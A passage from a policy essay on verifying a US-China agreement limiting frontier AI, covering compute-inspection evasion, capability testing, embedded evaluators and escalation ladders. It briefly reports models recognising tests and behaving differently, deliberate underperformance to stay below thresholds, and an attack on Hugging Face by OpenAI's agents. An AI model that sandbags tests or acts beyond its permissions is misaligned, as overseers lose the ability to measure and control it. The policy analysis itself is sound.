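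A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is fairly well suited to inspection, because a run that exceeded it would need either several years or a site large enough to find. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to police, because a run on 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. For that limit, inspectors would depend mainly on the chip register and on information from people.

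The evader also has to choose between a smaller site and a shorter run. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a hidden site with 10,000 chips. Over a 290-day run, their chance of finding it is about 88%. To do equally well against a 29-day run on 100,000 chips, they would need an 88% chance of finding the site in a single month. The larger site should be easier to see, and inspectors could also find it during construction. But if they needed three months to confirm a discovery, the shorter run would be over before they finished.

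Active concealment would lower these chances. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. To hide even 10,000, the evader would have to conceal about $300 million of chip purchases, the gap those chips left in the register, a building, its power supply and heat, the people who built and ran it, and the transfer of data in and the finished model out. Noticing any one of these would give inspectors grounds for a challenge inspection.

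Distributed training weakens the satellite check most. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, but each small site would use only 0.75 megawatts. Training across separate sites is less efficient, although developers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Splitting the project leaves just as many chips missing from the register and adds buildings, staff and traffic between the sites.

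Newer chips allow the same training run to fit in a smaller site. If a new chip were four times as fast as an H100 and used twice the power, 2,500 of them could complete the 290-day run on 7.5 megawatts, at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Continued chip production also gives a state more chips to divert, which shortens breakout time. As a result, in one of Gan's examples, the monitoring needed to deter cheating during a pause is worthwhile only for the first 18.9 months. Within a few years, an agreement that relied on today's detection methods would have to limit chip production, lower its thresholds or improve its inspections.

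Small research runs may escape all of these inspection methods. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and say the methods will not necessarily work for anything smaller. But a discovery that makes training much cheaper might come from a series of experiments that each use a few chips for a few days. Inspectors would probably miss those experiments, even if they found the large run that later used the discovery.

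### Which checks could start now?

The least technical checks are ready now. The United States and China could declare their large data centres, install cameras, open purchase records, admit inspectors to count chips, and set up interviews and whistleblower programmes. They already watch each other with satellites and spies. Power meters at data centre entrances are ordinary equipment, but the software that interprets their readings needs trials at real sites.

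Another group of checks might take from a few months to about two years to develop. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months. Limits on the connections between groups of chips probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart also think that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. They think engineers could then add it to existing chips. A working prototype would still be far from able to protect millions of chips against a hostile government.

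It will take longer to develop secure features inside chips, trusted clusters for rerunning secret work, and methods for proving mathematically that a training run followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and proof of compliance do not yet exist at "governance grade", although many treaty proposals depend on them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects, then test attacks by world-class security experts, before mass production. Open testing carries a risk because research on verification can also guide evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. Funding has been small for the task. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for secure monitoring processors in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

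Until the technical checks mature, governments can make up for some of the checks' weaknesses by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, trace its cables and question its staff relies less on sophisticated sensors, but states have been most reluctant to grant that access. As a simpler alternative, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who cannot establish what a group of chips is doing can require the operator to switch it off, and a cluster without power is easy to check. With the tools available in 2026, the two governments could verify that chips were idle much more confidently than that busy chips were obeying the rules.

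## How can a rival's AI capabilities be inspected without taking its secrets?

A state could declare every AI chip it owns, keep each training run below the agreed limit and still develop capabilities its rival doesn't expect. Its researchers might discover a more efficient way to train, put an existing model through months of post-training, or set an unreleased model to work on its own successor, which uses power in much the same way as serving customers. None of these requires a large new training run, so inspectors who want to know what a rival's AI can do have to examine the AI itself. The more closely they examine it, the more they learn about how to build it.

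### The observability argument

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress undermines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it detects the bid in time, and Arnold doubts that either superpower would.

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress. Tracking these would not reveal a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold would also track algorithms, talent and energy, although satellites cannot detect algorithms.

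Progress may also be too fast for analysts to follow. A state that sees alarming but unclear signs can attack at once, or wait for better information and perhaps lose everything. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, which gives both a reason to strike first.

Frontier AI development is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, some of which work at several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier job of monitoring its rival because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but foreign spies find it harder to get inside the companies. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that AI tools could help with verification once development became less centralised. Arnold objects that those tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

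Finally, a state that spies on a rival's AI progress can also steal its secrets. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes a former American diplomat, Jeannette Chu, who values talks with China partly because they help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read such remarks, which give them a reason to say less. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is.

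Poor information can lead to two opposite mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and prompt an attack on a harmless project. Or they might fail to notice a new AI architecture and do nothing until China had won the race.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose State B thinks there is a 5% chance that State A is secretly running an intelligence recursion. Its analysts would notice a real recursion 80% of the time, but would also raise an alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If they raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is

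(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, that chance would rise to about 81%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why State B has reason to check an alarm before acting on it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that states racing towards superintelligence would spy on one another and fear sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Without cooperation, bad information could push these states into early or mistaken attacks. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that MAIM's escalation ladders, talks and transparency would reduce these dangers.

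Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's laboratories easier to see. But a state committed to sabotage may act on a false alarm it would otherwise have ignored, so the threat of sabotage can make poor information more dangerous even though it did not cause the poor information. Their practical disagreement with Arnold is smaller than it looks. Arnold calls MAIM a necessary starting point and wants better observation and clear thresholds for action, and Hendrycks and Khoja already recommend verification.

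### Testing a rival's released models

States could examine a rival's AI in several ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most.

| Form of inspection | What inspectors learn | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests of released models** | What the public version can do | Almost nothing, if the developer has already published the model |
| **Agreed tests run by the developer** | The scores the developer reports | The scores, and the test questions to the developer |
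| **Tests by a neutral body on the premises** | What unreleased models can do | The models' answers, and perhaps their reasoning |
| **Evaluators embedded in the laboratory** | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Potentially code, methods and plans |
| **Interviews with staff** | Problems and practices that the records leave out | Anything an employee lets slip |

Governments already test released models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

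The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI, which ran the tests, has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

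The US government's testers at CAISI reached a similar result, matching GLM-5.2's cyber skills to the same four-month-old American model and its overall abilities to one released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together before its developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

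Testing quickly does not help if nobody acts on the results. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

Tests like these put little burden on the inspected side, but they cover only the models a company has chosen to release. The best model inside a laboratory may be months ahead of the best public one. A state could hide a dangerous model by keeping it unreleased, and the inspectors' results would not change. More tests of public models therefore cannot rule out a secret advantage. Qian notes that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worry that China has such an advantage.

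The arrangement is also lopsided. American testers can download China's leading models and examine them in private. The best American models are closed, so Chinese testers have to use them through the developer's own service, where the developer can see their questions or deny them access.

### Tests inside the laboratory

To learn about unreleased models, a state could begin by asking the developer to test them and report the results. Such reports can mislead even when the scores are accurate, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of them not public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at three to six months.

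CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's science tests and got the same result, so DeepSeek does not seem to have invented its scores. The estimates differed mainly because they were based on different tests. Two governments could avoid that by agreeing on a list of tests before anyone trains the model. But the developer could still test a weaker model than its best, which is why Scher and Thiergart think self-reported results give very little confidence by themselves.

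A neutral body could run the tests instead, using the developer's computers so that the model never leaves the building. The American industry has tried something close to this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that, apart from cases noted in the report, none of the companies removed information that mattered to its conclusions. It is encouraging that fierce competitors let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, but all four are American companies that volunteered, and none suspected METR of working for a hostile military.

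The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These help an evaluator see why a model did something, but they also help anyone trying to copy it. Tom's Hardware reports that hiding them is one of the measures American companies have taken against distillation. An inspector could read them on site and take away only a conclusion.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

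Even a good test of an internal model does not show how the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger can also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every running copy of a model. An intelligence recursion would be even harder to find with a test, because it is something a laboratory does rather than a skill of one of its models, but evaluators who spent months inside the laboratory might notice it.

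In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic started giving METR such access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

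OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets them out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and can read transcripts from earlier training runs and tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can remove confidential information from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

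In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The companies have reason to be cautious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they feared evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working at two laboratories at once. But information about a model's risks can also be a trade secret, and the two sides then argue over what to publish. This overlap would be a bigger problem between rival states. A detailed account of how AI speeds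 up a laboratory's research would be good evidence of a recursion, but would also help a rival start one.

Inspection can be difficult even when the company cooperates, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

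METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but told Reuters that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about what to include. Inspectors with a treaty right to enter, like those under the INF Treaty, would have less reason for this caution.

### Talking to the staff

Employees know things that reports leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that employees help evaluators notice what they are missing. She complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluator groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

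Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company might limit what such conversations give away. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They cannot publish what they learn from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

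Rival states could let an inspector treat an engineer's remark as a lead, ask for the records that would confirm it, and report any refusal to provide them. This would protect secrets better than publishing what the engineer said. But if the inspected state chose whom the inspector interviewed, it would choose people who had seen nothing.

Staff also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An engineer who spoke to a rival government's inspectors would risk far more than a job. Scher and Thiergart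 therefore suggest interviewing staff under guarantees of safety and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

### How much can the tests measure?

All of these inspections rely partly on capability tests, and the most capable models are nearing the limit of what those tests can measure. For example, to enforce a rule for models that can do 40-hour tasks, inspectors would need tasks longer than METR's, and skilled people would have to spend a week on each one to establish how long it takes.

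Easy tests hide large differences. CAISI estimates ability from the difference between a model's skill, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI rates models' skill on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, but the gap almost disappears on a task that V4 solves 97% of the time, where GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8% of the time. CAISI's results followed this pattern. Both models scored 96% on one university's mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

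Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could train its model to fail or give it poor tools. Failing a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although passing proves that it has it. This is a problem for a regime whose inspectors mostly need to confirm that a dangerous ability is absent.

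### A test that reveals only yes or no

Rivals could limit leaks by letting inspectors learn only whether a model passes an agreed threshold. Suppose State A has promised to consult State B before using any model that can solve half of an agreed class of AI research problems. A test could then go as follows.

1. A neutral technical body writes a large pool of problems and keeps them secret. Experts from both states check a random sample for fairness, and the body discards that sample.
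2. State A's developer computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights and gives it to the inspectors.
3. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs only software both states have approved. The neutral body loads the problems. State B never sees the model, and State A never sees the problems.
4. The enclave marks the answers and releases only "yes" or "no", signed together with the model's fingerprint.
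5. Inspectors check that the models running in State A's declared data centres have fingerprints that the enclave has tested.

Under this approach, State A would be responsible for making a claim and the inspectors for checking it, much as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends for companies. METR (2026) has already done a looser version of this by reviewing Anthropic's own argument about the risks of automated research.

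The test needs many problems. With 100, a model that solves 45% on average would reach the 50% threshold by luck about 18% of the time. With 400, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The two states must also fix the threshold in advance. If State B could choose a new threshold for each test, each pass-or-fail result would halve the possible range of State A's score, and seven tests would reveal the score to within a percentage point.

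The cryptography is the most mature part. Scher and Thiergart think engineers know in principle how to prove that the tested model is the one in use, and in 2024 the pair expected a usable version within one to four years. Nvidia's chips already offer enclaves, but these share the weaknesses of other on-chip security features. Until engineers make them more secure, human inspectors could watch the tests, though they would see more of the rival's secrets.

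It is less clear how to get the model to perform at its full ability. The approved software could train the model further on similar problems before testing it, which might undo deliberate failure. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown its full ability. They also suggest that the two states could build an AI evaluator that both trust to run such experiments and report only the result. Nobody has built one that could resist manipulation by the model's owner.

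A fingerprint would stay the same if the developer gave the model better tools or ran thousands of copies together, though either could take the model past the threshold. It would change after any small update, and developers update their models often, so the inspectors would need a rule for when to test again. The enclave can also test only the models that State A presents. To find a hidden one, State B would depend on chip counts, informants and visible effects such as a sudden jump in productivity. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI research and cyber operations, the uses a rival would fear most, may have few visible effects.

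The United States and China could rehearse the whole inspection procedure on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Both already have its weights, so neither would reveal any secrets, and each could check the enclave's result against its own tests.

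## How should responses escalate when a violation is suspected?

Inspectors will eventually report a discrepancy, such as missing chips or an unexplained power reading, and the two governments will have to decide how to respond. The strategist Fred Iklé thought this decision mattered as much as detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of being found out deters a state only if it expects to lose more from the consequences than it gains from cheating (Ikle, 1960). Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called what to do after a violation is detected the fundamental question about compliance.

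A graduated response by State B is supposed to be strong enough that State A does not keep what it gained by cheating, but not so strong that it risks starting a war over a faulty sensor.

### Kahn, Schelling and Ostrom

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured a superpower crisis as a ladder with 44 rungs. According to the Harvard Crimson's 1965 review, the bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top rung is a "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal.

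Kahn used the escalation ladder to list a government's options, and did not think that taking one step committed a government to further escalation. According to passages from his book collected by the Hudson Institute, he thought governments hold back mainly because they fear that the other side will overreact. He also stressed the value of a "firebreak", a line that both sides can easily recognise. The clearest was the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Kahn warned that states can rarely restore such a line once someone has crossed it.

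Most of the rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder are of little use to an AI regime. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons among the rungs. Kahn was also describing a contest that either side might win by trying harder, whereas a state enforcing a rule wants the violation to stop and the agreement to survive.

Thomas Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat of harm coerces only if the other side can see the harm coming and can avoid it by giving way. Someone on the other side must also still be able to give way. In his example from the Second World War, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific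 islands to surrender. Similarly, a response to an AI violation should leave the accused government in control of its laboratories and in contact with its rival, or nobody will be able to order the project to stop.

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) identified graduated sanctions as one feature common to local communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. In the Philippines, for example, a federation of nine irrigation associations maintained a dam that the river could destroy three or four times a year. Members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work a year and missed only about two. The associations fined absentees, and their by-laws usually allowed them to suspend or expel offenders and confiscate their land.

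Ostrom was puzzled that the first penalties were often too low to make cheating unprofitable. Her later paper, *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, explains them as a source of information. The offender learns that others have noticed, and that they still trust him enough to ask for only a token payment. Everyone else learns that the monitors are doing their job. A light penalty also does little harm to someone who broke the rule by mistake. Ostrom reports that one of her students compared her eight principles with 33 other studies and found that 73% of the studies supported the principles moderately or strongly, although this tested the whole set rather than graduated sanctions alone.

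Two nuclear powers differ from Ostrom's villagers, who had a shared past, expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and had broadly similar wealth and skills. A villager who cheated also had to face many neighbours, while State A would face a single accuser with its own interest in the verdict. And one theft of water leaves the irrigation system intact, but if State A made one successful bid for superintelligence, State B might never get to impose a second penalty. Mild first sanctions therefore suit breaches well short of the redline, such as a late declaration or a small group of unregistered chips.

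### A ladder for AI

The United States and China could combine Ostrom's mild first steps with one of Kahn's firebreaks. The ladder below is an example, and its deadline for answering a query comes from the MIRI draft agreement.

| Rung | Evidence required | Who decides | How the accused clears itself | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query** | One unexplained alarm | Either state | Answers within five days | The other state accepts the answer in writing |
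| **Consultation** | An answer that does not fit the evidence | Either state | Shows records to engineers from both sides | The engineers record an agreed explanation |
| **Challenge inspection** | Specific information about a site | Either state, within a yearly quota | Admits inspectors | Inspectors report and leave |
| **Temporary halt of the disputed activity** | Two independent alarms, or refusal of an inspection | A joint technical panel | Shows that the chips are idle and completes the inspection | Lapses after 14 days unless the panel renews it |
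| **Loss of shared benefits** | A confirmed breach, or continued refusal | The other state, from an agreed list | Corrects the breach and accepts extra monitoring | Benefits return in stages on agreed dates |
| **Chip and trade sanctions** | A serious breach that continues | The other state and its allies | Shuts down the forbidden work under inspection | Sanctions end when inspectors confirm the shutdown |
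| **Coercive disruption** | Several independent kinds of evidence that a forbidden capability is close, and no slower measure that would work | The head of government | Stops the project and lets inspectors confirm it | Action stops on confirmation, and a review follows |

The first steps should be so routine that taking one is not an accusation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a query and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A state could ask why power use at a rival's data centre had doubled, without revealing what else it knew. In a challenge inspection, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No state would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

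A temporary halt removes the immediate danger before anyone has decided who is right. It also lets the accused state quickly show good faith, because idle chips are easy to check. The direct cost is modest. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3 billion. If they stay useful for four years, a 14-day halt wastes about $29 million. Lost business could cost far more if the site serves customers, so the halt should cover only the disputed work. The two states could also pay into a fund that compensates companies whose work turns out to be lawful.

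States can withdraw benefits only if the regime has created some, such as joint safety research or access to each other's models. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so it would have to relax those restrictions in return for compliance before it could threaten to cut off supplies. China would need leverage of its own, perhaps through the minerals that chipmakers use.

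Coercive disruption means interfering with the other state's project by stealth or force. The milder responses involve asking, looking, pausing or withholding, so the barrier against further escalation comes just before disruption.

State B could also respond to a violation by resuming the work it had given up. Iklé included this kind of response, which restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement. Restoration made some sense for weapons that both sides could count and rebuild. But if State A has started an intelligence recursion, State B would be starting a second one from behind, which would add a second risk of losing control. State B should therefore try to stop the forbidden work before trying to match it.

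### Two published ladders

The example ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues starts with espionage, then rises through covert sabotage, open sabotage and physical attack to wider hostilities. It has no rung for a question, a meeting or a pause, and the first step above espionage already crosses the firebreak. Their paper also recommends inspections, so that states don't have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether an attack is justified. The ladder makes sense as a list of what a state can do without its rival's consent, but a regime also needs cooperative steps, which should come first.

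The MIRI draft has more of these lower-level steps. If a query does not settle the matter, an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, can examine the evidence. If it finds a violation, it can restrict a state's AI work, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from seizing chips to sabotage and military attack. But the dispute procedure has no step for halting the suspected work before the council reaches a finding, so that work could continue while the two sides argue.

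Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. A state needs credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The state may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, and the council reviews the action.

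Similar treaties usually leave the use of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think clear consequences make the agreement more effective, and because doing so lets them limit how states use force. Their draft also commits every party, including the target, not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. That is a lot to expect of a nuclear power that has just been attacked and may believe it is innocent.

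### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose 5% of suspected projects are real violations, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not there is a violation. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, the check would flag 45 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 innocent projects, so only 32% of the flagged projects would be real violations.

A second independent check would flag about 40 of the 45 real violations but only nine or ten of the 95 innocent projects. The chance that a project with two alarms is a violation is therefore 81%. After n independent alarms, the chance is

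(0.05 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ).

The checks may not be independent. Two intelligence agencies may have studied the same satellite photograph, or two sensors may have the same software fault. The third column below shows the results if, half the time, all the checks rely on the same evidence and so are either all correct or all wrong.

| Alarms in a row | Chance of a violation if checks are independent | Chance if they share their evidence half the time | Share of violations that independent checks would flag every time |
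|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32% | 32% | 90% |
| Two | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Three | 97% | 46% | 73% |

When checks rely partly on the same evidence, a third alarm adds almost nothing. State B should therefore choose checks that would fail for different reasons, such as a power meter and private interviews with staff. It should also not insist on three alarms in a row before responding, because it would then miss more than a quarter of violations even if the checks were independent.

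These figures show why the low rungs should be used to gather information. If State B imposed sanctions after one alarm, it would punish an innocent rival about two times in three, without learning which times those were. If it ran a second independent check instead, the chance of a violation would either rise to 81% or fall back to 5%. Governments would also have to get used to inspections that find nothing. If State B used all 20 of a year's challenge inspections on projects with one alarm each, about 14 of those projects would be compliant.

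A refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of a violation, but innocent states sometimes refuse too, as Iraq did before 2003. If cheats refused 90% of the time and innocent states 30% of the time, a refusal after one alarm would raise the chance of a violation from 32% to 59%. The refusal is itself a breach and can justify a temporary halt, but it is far from proof that anyone is building superintelligence.

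How sure State B needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent rival, and M the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is better than doing nothing when the chance of a violation is above

F / (F + M).

A needless query does little harm, so even a small chance of a violation can justify one. If a needless attack would be nine times as bad as a missed violation, State B should be more than 90% sure before attacking. If a missed violation would be nine times as bad as a needless attack, State B needs to be only 10% sure, and a single alarm would be enough. A government that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction might reason this way. But the formula compares acting with doing nothing, and State B does better to run another check while there is time.

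### Is there enough time?

A response works only if

detection time + deliberation time + time to take effect < breakout time.

Much depends on how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, while Abecassis has suggested days or weeks. The draft he later wrote with Scher and colleagues gives "months or a few years". In the table, State B detects a year-long recursion after 90 days, with 275 days left, and a two-week recursion after three days, with 11 days left. The times for each rung are illustrative and include deliberation.

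| Rung | Days needed | Running total | Slow recursion, 275 days left | Fast recursion, 11 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 5 | 5 | Works | Works only if the activity has already stopped |
| **Consultation** | 5 | 10 | Works | Works only if the activity has already stopped |
| **Challenge inspection** | 10 | 20 | Works | Works only if the activity has already stopped |
| **Temporary halt** | 3 | 23 | Works | Works if it comes first |
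| **Loss of shared benefits** | 60 | 83 | Works | Too slow |
| **Chip and trade sanctions** | 180 | 263 | Works, barely | Too slow |
| **Coercive disruption** | 7 | 270 | Possible as a last resort | Possible only with advance preparation and little evidence |

Even the slow case leaves State B little time to spare. In Gan's example of a pause that has lasted two years, a follower could catch up with the frontier in 5.74 months. If State B took 90 days to notice the recursion, it could get as far as withdrawing shared benefits, with about two days left. If it took four months, it would run out of time while waiting for sanctions to work. Sanctions mainly stop State A from getting new chips, so they do little about a project that already has the chips it needs.

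If recursion takes only two weeks, State B cannot escalate one step at a time. The disputed work would have to halt first, with the query and inspection carried out during the pause. The two states could agree that certain alarms trigger this halt automatically. By the earlier arithmetic, about two-thirds of halts after one alarm would be needless. Companies might accept that if halts were rare and brief, and if they were compensated for the needless ones. If State A refused to stop, State B would have to choose between disruption and doing nothing, with very little evidence to guide it.

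Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are guesses. AI's growing role in research at Anthropic has so far sped up progress over months rather than days, which fits the slower estimate. But progress could speed up further once people no longer direct the work. Thresholds well below full autonomy would let the two states begin queries and inspections before a recursion starts, and the automatic halt could protect them if the faster estimate is right.

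Reacting quickly is also risky. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reproduced by Isegoria, Schelling writes that a force able to react within 15 minutes poses "an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. Missiles in hardened silos or submarines make that choice easier because they can survive an attack, which lets a government wait to see whether the warning was real. State B could similarly gain time by protecting its nuclear forces and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attack. This would make it safer to wait while State A pursued a military advantage, but it would do little to protect State B if State A lost control of its system.

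### Who decides that a violation has happened?

The two governments could see the same alarms, calculate correctly, and still disagree about how likely a violation is, because they started from different estimates. Suppose State A thinks 1% of suspected projects are violations, while State B thinks 20% are. After two independent alarms of the kind described above, State A should put the chance of a violation at 45% and State B at 95%.

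In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council has to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and the article on inspections does not exclude the accused state from the vote. China could apparently block an inspection requested by the United States, and vice versa. But a single state can take Protective Actions on its own judgement, and the council reviews them afterwards. A state that suspects a violation might therefore find it easier to justify an attack than to get an inspection approved, whereas a graduated system should make inspection easier than attack.

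Negotiators could fix this by making inspections go ahead by default, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With only two states on the council, each could have the right to a fixed number of inspections without a vote.

The two rivals could also separate fact-finding from the choice of response. A joint panel of engineers would report what sensors and inspectors found, how reliable each check was and whether the checks were independent. Governments would then choose from the responses that the agreement permits for that level of evidence. The lasting communities Ostrom studied had quick, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and such a panel could provide one if it met regularly rather than only in a crisis. But its engineers would work for the two rivals and might split along national lines. The agreement would need to specify what happens then, for example that a disputed halt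 ends after 14 days unless new evidence appears.

### When a small response looks like a large one

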